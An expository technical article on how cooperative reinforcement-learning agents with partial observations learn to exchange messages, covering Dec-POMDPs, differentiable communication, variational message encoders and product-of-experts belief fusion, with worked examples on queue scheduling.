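# Learned communication between cooperative agents that each see only part of the situation

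## Why agents with partial views send messages

Learned communication is a part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn at the same time to act in a shared environment. It concerns teams whose members (agents) earn a common reward but receive different information, such as robots searching separate rooms, cars approaching a junction from different roads, or schedulers in a data centre that each monitor a few of its servers. The agents develop a message format during training, without anyone specifying it in advance, because sharing information raises the reward they all receive.

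The hidden state is the true condition of the environment, which no agent observes in full. An observation is the information one agent receives about the hidden state at one step, and it may be partial, noisy or out of date. In one family of methods, each agent sends a probability distribution instead of a raw reading, and the receiver multiplies the distributions to get a single estimate.

### Three schedulers and three queues

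Jia, Tahir and Koeppl (2022), in *Decentralized Coordination in Partially Observable Queueing Networks*, study a small version of the data-centre problem. Three schedulers receive jobs and pass them to three servers. Each server has a queue with room for five jobs and finishes an average of 1.0 job per unit of time. Jobs reach each scheduler at random at an average rate of 0.9, so the total arrival rate is 2.7, close to the servers' combined capacity of 3.0. Each scheduler can send jobs to only two of the three queues and sees only the lengths of those two. If it sends a job to a full queue, the job is dropped and the whole team loses one point. Some of the lengths it sees are out of date, and it can't tell which.

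Suppose scheduler A sees queues 1 and 2, B sees 2 and 3, and C sees 1 and 3, so each queue is visible to two of the three schedulers. If A and B both see that queue 2 is short and send their waiting jobs there, the queue overflows, even though each scheduler made a sensible choice.

### The formal model

The standard model of a cooperative team whose agents have partial views is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' current actions. The components below follow *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026).

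| Component | Meaning | In the queue example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | A finite set of decision makers | The three schedulers |
| States S, with initial distribution b₀ | Every condition the environment can be in, and the probability of each at the start | The three queue lengths, 0 to 5 each: 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations |
| Actions | What each agent may do; one action from every agent makes a joint action a | How a scheduler splits its waiting jobs between its two queues |
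| Transition function T(s′ ∣ s, a) | The probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′ | Random arrivals and completions, plus the jobs just sent |
| Reward R(s, a) | One number per step for the whole team | −1 for each lost job |
| Observations | What each agent may receive; one from every agent makes a joint observation o | Two queue lengths, perhaps old |
| Observation function O(o ∣ s′, a) | The probability of joint observation o when joint action a has led to state s′ | The chance that each reading is current or late |
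| Horizon or discount factor γ | The number of steps, or a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | The length of one run |

This scheme can model late readings if the state includes recent queue lengths as well as current ones, because the observation function depends on the present state. The state then has many more than 216 possible combinations.

At each step, all agents choose actions simultaneously, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives one reward. Because the state is hidden, an agent needs memory. Its history is the list of its own past actions and observations, and its policy maps this history to an action or to a probability for each action. Amato warns that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

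The basic Dec-POMDP has no message channel. An agent can still inform the others through actions whose effects they observe. For example, agent A can fill queue 2, and agent B can read the new length. To model explicit messages, one adds a set of possible messages and a penalty for sending them.

### Beliefs, and why they differ

A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state given what an agent knows. Bayes' rule keeps it current. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, give the update for a team that pools all its actions and observations:

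b′(s′) = η · O(o ∣ s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ ∣ s, a) · b(s)

The sum is the probability of each next state s′, given the old belief b and the action a. Multiplying by O(o ∣ s′, a) gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and η rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. A single agent cannot run this update because it lacks its teammates' observations and often does not know their actions.

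Suppose A and B both start by giving queue 2 an even chance of being full. A full queue yields the reading "full" with probability 0.9, and a queue with room yields it with probability 0.3 because some readings are old. Now A reads "full" and B reads "not full". A's belief that the queue is full rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, while B's falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. Both have reasoned correctly from their own reading, but an agent with both readings would put the probability at (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.30, if the errors in the readings are independent.

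Teammates disagree because each bases its decisions on a different history. In *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025), Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman split each agent's history into a part that both agents hold and a part that the agent has not shared. In their example, two robots are looking for fires. Each has checked its own cell and found it empty, but has not told the other. Each is therefore unsure about the other's cell, and both choose the same plan, which is to swap places. Their actions are coordinated, but the move is wasted because both cells are empty. If they had shared their observations, they would have known this and gone to look at a third cell that neither knew much about.

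### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agents act, the environment returns rewards, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The policy is usually a neural network, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters along a gradient, the direction in which a small change would improve the result fastest.

A value function gives the total future reward expected after a given history under a given policy. During training, when an action turns out better than the value function predicted, the algorithm raises that action's probability.

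Most methods do not calculate beliefs exactly. Amato points out that the calculation requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a reinforcement learner typically lacks. If a network is to produce something like a belief, it has to learn how.

In centralized training with decentralized execution, the learning algorithm can use information that the agents won't have at run time. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can draw on every agent's observations and even the true state. At run time, in the strict form of the scheme, each agent acts only on its own history. Methods with communication also let it use the messages it receives.

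### The argument for messages

Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proved a precise version of the seemingly obvious claim that a team should gain from talking. Their proof, in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which first appeared in 2002, has four premises.

1. All agents receive the same reward, so none can gain by hiding or distorting what it knows.
2. Messages cost nothing.
3. Every message arrives intact within the same step, before anyone acts.
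4. An agent can put its whole observation into a message, its teammates know what the message means, and all of them remember everything they have seen and received.

If every agent broadcasts each observation as it comes in, the team can earn at least as much expected reward as it would under any other scheme, including silence. Each agent then holds the complete record, from which it can work out what its teammates would have sent under the other scheme, what it would have known itself, and what it would then have done. If every agent does the same thing it would have done under that scheme, the team earns the same expected reward. Full sharing does better than all other schemes when the complete record supports a joint action that the agents could not have found from their separate parts of it.

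Once all agents hold the same record, they can also follow one common plan. The team then acts as a single decision maker that receives joint observations and chooses joint actions, a model known as the multi-agent POMDP. This makes planning easier. Finding the best policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. Pynadath and Tambe show that free messages make the problem PSPACE-complete, the same class as planning for one agent, which takes essentially exponential time. The pooled belief now summarizes the whole history, and no agent has to reason about what its teammates might have seen.

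The guarantee is only that the best achievable reward cannot fall. Messages add nothing if every agent already observes the full state, or if no agent observes anything. Nor is a learner guaranteed to find the best policy. Amato counts the joint policies for four agents with four actions and five observations each and histories of ten steps. Without sharing, there are about 10^23,500,000. With sharing, the exponent has 29 digits. The larger set contains every policy in the smaller one, so the optimum cannot get worse, but a learner has much more to search and can easily end up with a mediocre policy.

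### Where the premises fail

The first premise holds by definition in a cooperative team. The others are in trouble.

Messages use bandwidth and computation. If every scheduler messages every teammate, three schedulers send six messages per step and a hundred send 9,900. When each message carries a penalty, the agents must decide whether it is worth sending, and the computational advantage of communicating disappears. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011, first published in 2004), Goldman and Zilberstein consider agents that obtain the full state whenever they exchange information. Even for these agents, finding the best time to communicate is as hard as the general problem without communication.

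Delay undermines the third premise. A late message about a queue can be worse than no message if the receiver treats it as current. Al-Husseini and colleagues list models in which messages arrive one or more steps late, get lost, or get through only intermittently. They also include cases where the agents' own actions affect whether a link stays open, such as flying into a radio-jammed area.

Pynadath and Tambe assume that all agents know the same model and interpret messages correctly. Learners violate this premise in a way that planners do not. At the start of training, a message is a number that the sender's network happens to produce, and the receiver's network has not yet learned to respond to it. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting deadlock, in which a useful message earns a reward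 only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and otherwise the sender learns to stop sending it.

In one very small game, one agent draws a random bit and may send one bit to the other. The other agent draws its own random bit and picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the two draws and the action add up to an even or an odd number. Until the receiver has learned to use the message, every message earns exactly zero on average, so ordinary trial-and-error learning gives the sender, on average, nothing to learn from.

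Messages can also make the learning signal noisier, a drawback the original argument did not consider because it did not involve training. In *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) analyse agents that exchange messages only during training, and only between the networks that estimate value. The sender draws each message at random from a distribution. On average the resulting policy gradient equals the one from centralized training without messages, but Zhu and colleagues prove that its variance is equal or higher, because the messages add their own randomness. The same inequality holds when noise corrupts the messages. The proof does not cover teams that also communicate at run time, where a message can improve the action enough to outweigh the noise it adds.

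### Gradients through the channel

In 2016 two groups got around the deadlock by making the message a real number instead of a symbol. The sender's network, the channel and the receiver's network then form one differentiable computation, so the receiver's error can be propagated back through the channel to adjust the sender directly.

Foerster and colleagues built this into differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL. During training, the sender's network outputs a real number, the channel adds Gaussian noise (with a standard deviation of 2 in most of the experiments), and a logistic function maps the result to between 0 and 1. At run time, the agent sends a single bit, which is 1 if the network's output is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise blurs values in the middle of the range, so training pushes messages towards the two ends, where rounding changes them little. In the small game above,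 the sender now gets a usable signal because the gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did, and no longer averages out to zero.

For comparison with DIAL, Foerster and colleagues also trained agents that choose messages by trial and error, as if messages were ordinary actions. In one test, a riddle, prisoners visit a room one at a time, can leave a signal only by setting a light switch, and must announce when all of them have been there. With three agents, both methods learned the best policy and clearly beat a team without messages. With four, DIAL with one network shared by all agents did best, while trial-and-error agents with separate networks did no better than the team without messages. In a second task, each agent had to name a handwritten digit that only its partner could see, using one-bit messages. DIAL solved it, but the trial-and-error method failed. Both tasks were designed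 to require communication, so the results are good evidence that gradients help agents find a code, but they don't show how much a code helps when agents can do reasonably well without messages.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, took the same idea further and kept the messages continuous at run time. In their CommNet, each agent's network turns its observation into a hidden vector h, an intermediate list of numbers. With J agents, agent j receives the average of its teammates' vectors,

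cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) · Σ hₖ, summed over all k ≠ j,

and the next layer computes a new hidden vector from hⱼ and cⱼ. The exchange can repeat several times before anyone acts. Dividing by J − 1 keeps the message on the same scale when agents join or leave.

In a test with five levers, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each pull one, and the reward grows with the number of different levers pulled. CommNet agents, which exchange messages, reached 94% of the maximum when trained with reinforcement learning, while agents without messages reached 59%. This gap slightly overstates the benefit of messages, because those without messages did worse than chance. Five agents pulling levers at random would cover about 67% of them on average (1 − 0.8⁵).

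A simulated traffic junction is a more convincing case. A run failed if it had at least one collision. The simplest network failed in 20.6% of runs without messages and in 2.2% with CommNet. The advantage grew when Sukhbaatar and colleagues reduced how far each car could see, as one would expect if messages help by pooling observations. On a harder layout of four connected junctions, however, the failure rates were 26.9% and 22.5%, a gap smaller than the spread of about six points in each rate over five training runs.

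CommNet's average is also a crude way to combine evidence. If scheduler A sends B a vector based on current queue readings and C sends one based on old readings, the average gives both vectors equal weight. Either sender's network could in principle learn to encode how reliable its readings are, but the averaging rule doesn't require this.

Much of the later work tries to make communication more selective. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites methods that weight messages by relevance, restrict them to a learned graph of links, or use a gate to control sending. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) compared 29 publications and found no method that is best for every problem.

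The first of three design questions is what an agent should send, which could be its reading, a learned vector, or an estimate with its uncertainty. The second is how the receiver should combine messages with its own information so that a precise report counts for more than a vague one. The third is which teammates the receiver should listen to, since every message uses resources and some are misleading. In the attention-based variational communication model, which Jia and colleagues built for the queues, each scheduler sends a probability distribution. The model multiplies these distributions together and uses attention, a set of learned weights on the messages, to choose which teammates to listen to.

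## Messages as probability distributions: variational encoders

A variational encoder is a neural network that maps an observation to a probability distribution over a latent variable, an unobserved vector z that compactly describes the hidden state. The distribution is usually a Gaussian, so the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of z. An agent that sends both gives its teammates an estimate of z and a measure of its uncertainty.

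Suppose scheduler A reports that queue 2, which has room for five jobs, holds about four. The chance that the queue is full (a value above 4.5) is about 5% if the standard deviation σ is 0.3, but 37% if σ is 1.5. Scheduler B might reasonably send a job in the first case and hold back in the second, although the means are identical. With a plain vector like CommNet's, the receiver would have to learn which numbers indicate reliability. A variance has a fixed mathematical role, so it can go into a fixed formula. Sending a variance with each mean doubles the length of the message.

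### The variational autoencoder

These encoders come from the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. The model assumes that data arise in two steps. A value z is drawn from a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and then the data x are drawn from a distribution p(x ∣ z), which a network called the decoder computes. The encoder q(z ∣ x) works backward from the data to the values of z that probably produced them.

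Ideally, training would maximize log p(x), the log of the probability that the model gives to the real data. That requires an integral over every possible z, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. Jensen's inequality (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs) gives a limit that a computer can estimate:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x ∣ z)] − KL(q(z ∣ x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z ∣ x)

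The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its reconstruction term measures how well the decoder recovers x from a z that the encoder produced. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, and is zero when they are equal. With a standard Gaussian prior, each component of z contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to this divergence.

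The ELBO falls short of log p(x) by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the one given by Bayes' rule. Raising the ELBO therefore pushes the encoder's variance towards its correct value, at least in principle. For example, suppose z has the standard prior, x equals z plus noise with variance 0.25, and the agent observes x = 1. Bayes' rule then gives z a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, and log p(x) is −1.43.

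| Encoder's output | Reconstruction term | KL term | ELBO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct: mean 0.8, variance 0.2 | −0.71 | 0.72 | −1.43 |
| Too narrow: mean 0.8, variance 0.05 | −0.41 | 1.34 | −1.75 |
| Same as the prior: mean 0, variance 1 | −4.23 | 0 | −4.23 |

The narrow distribution reconstructs x better, but its KL term more than cancels the gain.

Training also requires gradients to pass through the random draw. Reparameterization makes this possible by writing the draw as z = μ + σ·ε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian. For example, if μ = 0.8, σ = 0.45 and ε = −1.2, then z = 0.26. All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on the network, so gradients can flow through μ and σ. DIAL's noisy channel used a similar trick with a fixed amount of noise, whereas here the network sets the amount.

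### Three training targets

A standard autoencoder reconstructs its own input, but a designer can give the decoder a different target, or remove the decoder and train the encoder on reward alone. This choice determines what information the messages contain.

| Training target | What training requires | What scheduler A's message tends to contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the agent's own observation | The agent's observations | The lengths of queues 1 and 2 as A read them, even if the readings are old |
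| Predict the hidden state | The true state, usually from a simulator | A's best estimate of the current lengths, including a guess about queue 3 |
| Increase the reward | Only the reward | Whatever improves teammates' actions, perhaps just whether queue 2 is nearly full |

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) uses reconstruction of observations to get around the deadlock between senders and receivers. Each agent compresses an image of its surroundings into 128 numbers. An autoencoder turns these into a discrete message, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the numbers from that message. The agents train separately and exchange no gradients. Because each message depends on what the sender saw, receivers have a consistent signal to learn from before any message has earned a reward. The messages are deterministic and carry no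 variance.

However, this target favours whatever takes up the most room in the observation, whether or not a teammate needs it. It also can't correct a bad reading, because a decoder that perfectly rebuilds an out-of-date queue length has zero training error.

Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, train on the true state instead. Their agents send no messages, but each has a model that outputs the kind of belief an agent could send. During pre-training, an encoder produces z from the agent's history and the true state, and a decoder predicts the state from the history and z. Pritz and Leung then discard the encoder, since it needs the true state, draw several values of z from the prior, and average the means and variances that the decoder predicts.

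In three of four grid-world tasks, agents with this belief model ended with higher returns than two baselines that learned their memory from reward alone. All the methods failed at the fourth task, HoneyComb. Two of its ten agents know which corners give the highest rewards, and the other eight can only find out by watching those two move. Pritz and Leung had trained the belief model on random movements, which probably revealed nothing about the corners. Either informed agent could have told the others in a message.

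*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) combines a state target with real messages. In its method, BEPAL, each agent summarizes its history in a hidden vector and broadcasts it when a learned gate allows. During training, a decoder must also predict every agent's movements and future rewards from this vector, and the simulator supplies the right answers. In one test, five agents searched a 12 × 12 grid with obstacles for a stationary prey. They needed 22.2 steps on average with these predictions and 39.4 without them, close to the limit of 40. In a football drill with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, the success rate was 84% with the predictions and 8% without. Predicting movements mattered far more than predicting rewards. Removing only the movement target reduced the success rate to 19%.

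This is strong evidence that the reward alone was a poor training signal in these tasks. It is weaker evidence about messages, because the same hidden vector also determines the agent's own actions. Some of the improvement may come from agents understanding their situation better, regardless of the messages they send. BEPAL's vectors have no variance either.

*M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the state target to the receiver. A learned scoring network picks the most important components of each sender's observation (60% of them in the main tests), and the sender transmits only those. The receiver combines what arrives into one vector, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the whole state from it. Another network predicts the team's joint action from two successive vectors, which encourages the receiver to keep information about what its teammates are doing.

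Sun and colleagues rate each method by its improvement over a version without messages, divided by the share of information it sends. On StarCraft battles, M2I2 scores 98.7% and the best older method, MASIA, scores 46.5%. Without the division, M2I2 still leads, with an improvement of about 59 points to MASIA's 46.5. In Hallway, where agents in separate corridors have to reach a goal at the same moment, both methods improve by about 99 points, so M2I2's advantage there is that it sends less information.

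Training on reward alone, as in DIAL and CommNet, can produce the shortest messages because nothing forces the network to keep details that no teammate uses. But the numbers in those messages have no defined meaning, so a variance learned this way is whatever value helped increase reward and may not measure the sender's uncertainty.

### A price on information

The KL term penalizes the information a message carries. Averaged over all observations, it is at least as large as the mutual information between the observation and z, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If the encoder ignores the observation and always outputs the prior, the KL term is zero and z carries no information about the observation. The KL term is 2.25 nats, or about 3.3 bits, for a precise message with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2, but only 0.09 nats for a vague one with mean 0.4 and standard deviation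 0.9.

Multiplying the KL term by a weight sets the penalty per nat. The network then keeps a detail only if it improves the rest of the training objective by more than the penalty it adds. When the rest of the objective is success at a task, researchers call this a variational information bottleneck.

Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use such a bottleneck for teams with very short messages. Their method, BVME, builds on GACG, which learns a sparse graph of links between agents. For each agent, a network mixes the features of its neighbours into a short vector. BVME turns that vector into a mean and a variance, draws a sample, and uses the sample to estimate the value of the agent's possible actions. The prior has mean zero and an adjustable standard deviation σ₀, so each component costs

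½ · ((σ² + μ²) / σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀² / σ²)).

The designer separately fixes the length of the vector at a fraction r of the observation's length. At r = 0.05, BVME did better than GACG, a fully connected method called DICG and the silent method QMIX on all six tasks, five of them StarCraft battles and one a game of tag. On two of the smaller battle maps, it won 5 to 10% more often than GACG with vectors of the same length. It also held up against GACG with longer vectors:

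| Method and vector length | Win rate, 3s5z map | Win rate, 8m_vs_9m map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GACG, r = 0.30 | 0.868 | 0.788 |
| BVME, r = 0.05 | 0.916 | 0.841 |
| BVME, r = 0.075 | 0.873 | 0.802 |
| BVME, r = 0.10 | 0.868 | 0.783 |

BVME oddly does best with the shortest vectors and only matches GACG at r = 0.10. If the bottleneck helped by preserving useful information, longer vectors shouldn't hurt. The noise may instead make learning more stable, or the differences may partly reflect chance, since each figure averages only five training runs. Tuning also matters, as the win rate on 8m_vs_9m ranged from 0.783 to 0.882 across nine combinations of KL weight and σ₀, a wider gap than that between BVME and GACG. Adding BVME to DICG's fully connected graph made almost no difference: 0.86 with and without it on one map, and 0.82 against 0.80 on the other.

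Duan and colleagues also trained a version with the same KL penalty that uses the mean, without noise, to choose actions. Its win rate was lower, at 0.82 against 0.88 on 3s5z and 0.72 against 0.80 on 8m_vs_9m. They suggest that this version can avoid the penalty by shrinking σ to zero, but the logarithm in their formula makes the penalty infinite as σ approaches zero. It is more likely to keep the penalty low by shrinking the mean, because without noise, tiny differences in the mean can carry any amount of detail while adding almost nothing to the penalty.

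The same reasoning applies to BVME, which also uses the mean without noise at run time. The KL term affects what the network learns to keep, but once training ends, only the length of the vector limits how much information a message can carry.

### Messages that stay useful when cut short

Some channels deliver only the beginning of a message. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies messages of 32 numbers of which only the first k arrive. An ordinary bottleneck produces all 32 at once, so the important ones don't necessarily come first.

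The AH-VIB method generates the numbers in a message one at a time. The mean and variance of each number depend on the agent's observation and on the numbers already drawn, which the network weights using attention. No number depends on a later one, so if a message is cut short, the part that arrives doesn't rely on the missing part.

This ordering alone doesn't make the early numbers valuable, so Vindbjerg and colleagues add another loss. During training, a network called a critic estimates the team's future reward. AH-VIB compares the estimate Q_full for complete messages with the estimate Q_k for messages cut at a random point, and pays a penalty of max(0, Q_full − Q_k). The algorithm treats Q_full as a constant here, so it can't reduce the penalty by making complete messages worse. The loss to minimize is

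−Q_full + 0.001 · KL + 0.05 · max(0, Q_full − Q_k).

In the test, three agents with narrow fields of view explored a 50 × 50 grid and scanned three rectangular objects. During training, about 30% of each message arrived on average. When only the first quarter of each message arrived, AH-VIB had an average return of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with −6.2 and 21.6 for an ordinary bottleneck. When only a tenth arrived (three numbers), AH-VIB had the best average return, ahead of CommNet at −1.8 and MADDPG, a standard method with learned messages but no bottleneck, at −5.4. With complete messages, CommNet did slightly better than AH-VIB, at −0.1 compared with −0.4.

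The ordinary bottleneck did no better with complete messages, scoring −7.3, so truncation can't be its main problem. The reward suggests that the very low returns come from agents crowding together. Scanning every visible surface earns about 0.67 in total, while the penalty for each pair of agents within three cells of each other is 0.5 per step, or 100 over a whole 200-step episode. AH-VIB does better mostly because its agents rarely crowd together.

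AH-VIB may still order its messages well, but these results don't isolate that ability. A variant that drops attention but keeps the ordering and the truncation penalty reached a similar return in training, but Vindbjerg and colleagues report no truncation results for it. All the comparisons use three training runs.

### Messages as a shared latent variable

In the designs so far, each agent encodes its own information and the receiver decides what to do with it. Another approach treats the messages themselves as the latent variable of one model that covers the whole team. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call their version MARL-CPC, where CPC stands for collective predictive coding. Agent i draws a symbol mᵢ from a distribution that depends on its observation xᵢ. The symbols of all agents form the joint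 message m, and each agent's decoder has to rebuild that agent's own observation from m. The ELBO for the whole team splits into one part per agent:

Jᵢ = E[log p(xᵢ ∣ m)] − KL(q(mᵢ ∣ xᵢ) ‖ p(mᵢ))

Each agent can maximize its own part while treating the others' symbols as fixed inputs, so no gradients pass between agents. If the KL term disappears and each decoder reads only its own agent's symbol, the result is the method of Lin and colleagues.

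Because the reward plays no part in this objective, agents can learn to inform others without gaining anything from it. Yoshida and Taniguchi tested this with two agents that each choose left or right and earn separate rewards, though only one sees the correct answer. Agents that learned messages by trial and error did no better than silent ones, since the informed agent had no reason to send anything useful. Agents using MARL-CPC came close to the maximum combined reward of 2. When the game was changed so that both agents had to be right to earn anything, agents that learned by trial and error also communicated successfully, but they learned more slowly than those using MARL-CPC and ended with a lower reward.

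A further test replaced the messages of trained MARL-CPC agents with zeros or random values. Over 100 trials, both replacements significantly reduced performance in the left-or-right game and in a harder game called Observer. The agents therefore relied on the messages. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because a network that has always received meaningful messages may perform badly on any unfamiliar input.

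MARL-CPC encodes only the current observation. *Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) gives each agent a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next, and derives messages from the model's internal state, so a message can include things the agent saw earlier. In the Observer task, one agent sees where a reward lies on a 4 × 4 grid and the other has to dig there. In the CatchApple task, one agent watches an object fall and sometimes loses sight of it, while the other has to be in the right column before it lands.

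| Agents | Observer return | CatchApple return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model, no messages | 0.48 | 5.93 |
| MARL-CPC, four 5-way symbols | 6.81 | 5.52 |
| Dreamer-CPC, one 20-way symbol | 19.72 | 20.47 |
| Dreamer-CPC, four 5-way symbols | 39.85 | 28.53 |
| World model, shared observations | 53.63 | 38.21 |

The agents with a world model and no messages did badly, so the world model alone doesn't explain the gain. Memory in the messages doesn't fully explain it either. In Observer, the current observations already contain everything the team needs, yet Dreamer-CPC still did far better than MARL-CPC. The message format also matters, for reasons other than capacity. Observer has 16 possible locations, so one symbol with 20 values could identify any of them, but using four symbols with fewer values each doubled the return. Some codes are apparently easier to learn than others. Takayama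 and colleagues did not examine what the agents' messages contain.

In both methods, the "shared" variable is a row of separate symbols, one from each agent. Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, come closer to a single variable. Their two agents infer the same continuous message, and the model approximates the joint estimate by multiplying the agents' distributions. However, the agents exchange only samples, because Nomura and colleagues consider it unrealistic to send a distribution's parameters.

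### Does the variance measure real uncertainty?

AH-VIB also sends samples, and BVME uses only the mean at run time. No receiver in these systems gets a teammate's variance and relies on it, so the performance results above can't show whether the variances are accurate. That accuracy matters a great deal once a formula uses the variances to weight each message.

The ELBO is highest at the correct variance only if the decoder is accurate and the KL term has a weight of 1. In the earlier example with x = 1, a weight of 0.1 moves the best variance from 0.2 to 0.024, so the encoder reports about eight times the precision it should. A wrong assumption about the decoder's noise distorts the variance similarly, as does any limit on the variance's range. BVME keeps σ at 0.01 or above, and its best σ₀ on the 3s5z map was also 0.01. With that σ₀, raising σ to 0.1 would add about 47 nats per component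 to the KL term, so the network can hardly use a larger σ to indicate uncertainty.

The variance also depends on the training target. If the decoder learns to rebuild the agent's own observation, the variance reflects how well z accounts for that reading, so scheduler A can encode an old reading of queue 2 very precisely. The variance will grow when readings may be old only if training compares the prediction with the actual queue.

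The best evidence comes from Pritz and Leung, who did train on the true state. In one of their tasks, a treasure lies in one of three corners and an "oracle" in the fourth reveals which. Before the agent visited the oracle, the model's average prediction lay near the middle of the three corners, with a large variance. Afterwards, the predictions separated by corner and the variance shrank. The predictions changed as they should, but this is a visual check of one agent in one task. It also shows a limit of the Gaussian, which can't represent three separate possible locations and instead peaks between them, where there is no treasure.

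Averaging the decoder's variances can also understate uncertainty. If different draws of z gave low-variance predictions at different corners, the average variance would be small even though the treasure's location was very uncertain. The full variance also includes the spread of the means.

A proper test would compare predictions with true states not used in training. The squared error divided by the reported variance should average about 1, and for Gaussian errors about 90% of the true values should lie within 1.64 standard deviations of the mean. Current and old readings have to be checked separately, because an overall average can hide errors in the reported variance. If half of the readings are current, with an error variance of 0.2, and half are old, with an error variance of 1.8, an encoder that always reports a variance of 1 passes the test on average, even though its reported variance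 does not distinguish the more reliable readings from the less reliable ones.

The test should also use data from the trained team, because agents that have learned to act visit different states from agents that move at random, as HoneyComb showed. If z has no direct meaning, the test has to decode it and compare the decoder's predictions with the true state. A further experiment would swap the variances between messages while keeping the means unchanged. If the team still performs just as well, the agents were not using the variances.

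## Combining beliefs by multiplying them

A product of experts combines several probability distributions, called experts, by multiplying their densities and rescaling the result so that it integrates to one. In a team, the experts come from the agents' messages.

In the earlier example of queue 2, scheduler A put the probability of a full queue at 0.75, and B put it at 0.125. Multiplying gives 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.094 for "full" and 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.219 for "not full". Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.30 and 0.70, the same answer that Bayes' rule gave for an agent with both readings.

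This worked only because both schedulers started from an even chance. If the queue is full 20% of the time and neither scheduler has a reading, each should assign a probability of 0.2 to the queue being full. Multiplying their beliefs gives 0.04 for full and 0.64 for not full, which rescales to a 0.06 probability of full. The schedulers have become more confident that the queue has room without any new evidence, because both beliefs include the prior and the product counts it twice.

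### Dividing out the prior

*Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Wu and Goodman, 2018) derives the correct rule. Its multimodal variational autoencoder (MVAE) handles data that come in several forms, or modalities, such as a photo and its caption. Each modality has its own encoder and decoder, and all of them share one latent variable z. In a team, each agent's observation can serve as a modality.

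The derivation assumes that the observations x₁, …, x_N are independent given z. For the queues, this means that once the true length is fixed, the error in A's reading carries no information about the error in B's, which is false if both rely on the same faulty sensor. Under this assumption, Bayes' rule gives

p(z ∣ x₁, …, x_N) ∝ p(z) · Π p(xᵢ ∣ z),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling" and Π multiplies over all agents. Bayes' rule for a single agent gives p(xᵢ ∣ z) = p(z ∣ xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / p(z). Substituting this puts N copies of the prior in the denominator, and one of them cancels with the p(z) in front. The factors p(xᵢ) don't depend on z, so rescaling removes them:

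p(z ∣ x₁, …, x_N) ∝ Π p(z ∣ xᵢ) / p(z)^(N−1)

The combined belief of N agents is the product of their individual beliefs divided by the prior raised to the power N − 1. For the two schedulers without readings, dividing 0.04 by 0.2 and 0.64 by 0.8 restores the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.

A designer can apply this formula directly, with encoders that estimate each p(z ∣ xᵢ). Wu and Goodman call that version MVAE-Q, for "quotient". In their preferred version, each single belief is itself a product, q̃(z ∣ xᵢ) · p(z), and the encoder outputs only the first factor. The N beliefs then bring N priors with them, the division removes N − 1, and one remains:

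q(z ∣ x₁, …, x_N) ∝ p(z) · Π q̃(z ∣ xᵢ)

When agents combine beliefs by multiplying them, the sender transmits only the evidence in its observation, without the prior, and the receiver multiplies in the prior once. An agent with an uninformative reading should therefore send a distribution with a very large variance. If it sent the prior, the receiver would count the prior twice.

### The Gaussian formulas

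When the prior and all the experts are Gaussian, the product is Gaussian too. Precision, T = 1/σ², is the convenient quantity here. The log of a Gaussian density is a quadratic in z, in which −T/2 multiplies z² and Tμ multiplies z. Multiplying densities adds their logs, so these coefficients simply add up. With T₀ and μ₀ for the prior,

T = T₀ + Σ Tᵢ,  μ = (T₀μ₀ + Σ Tᵢμᵢ) / T,  σ² = 1/T.

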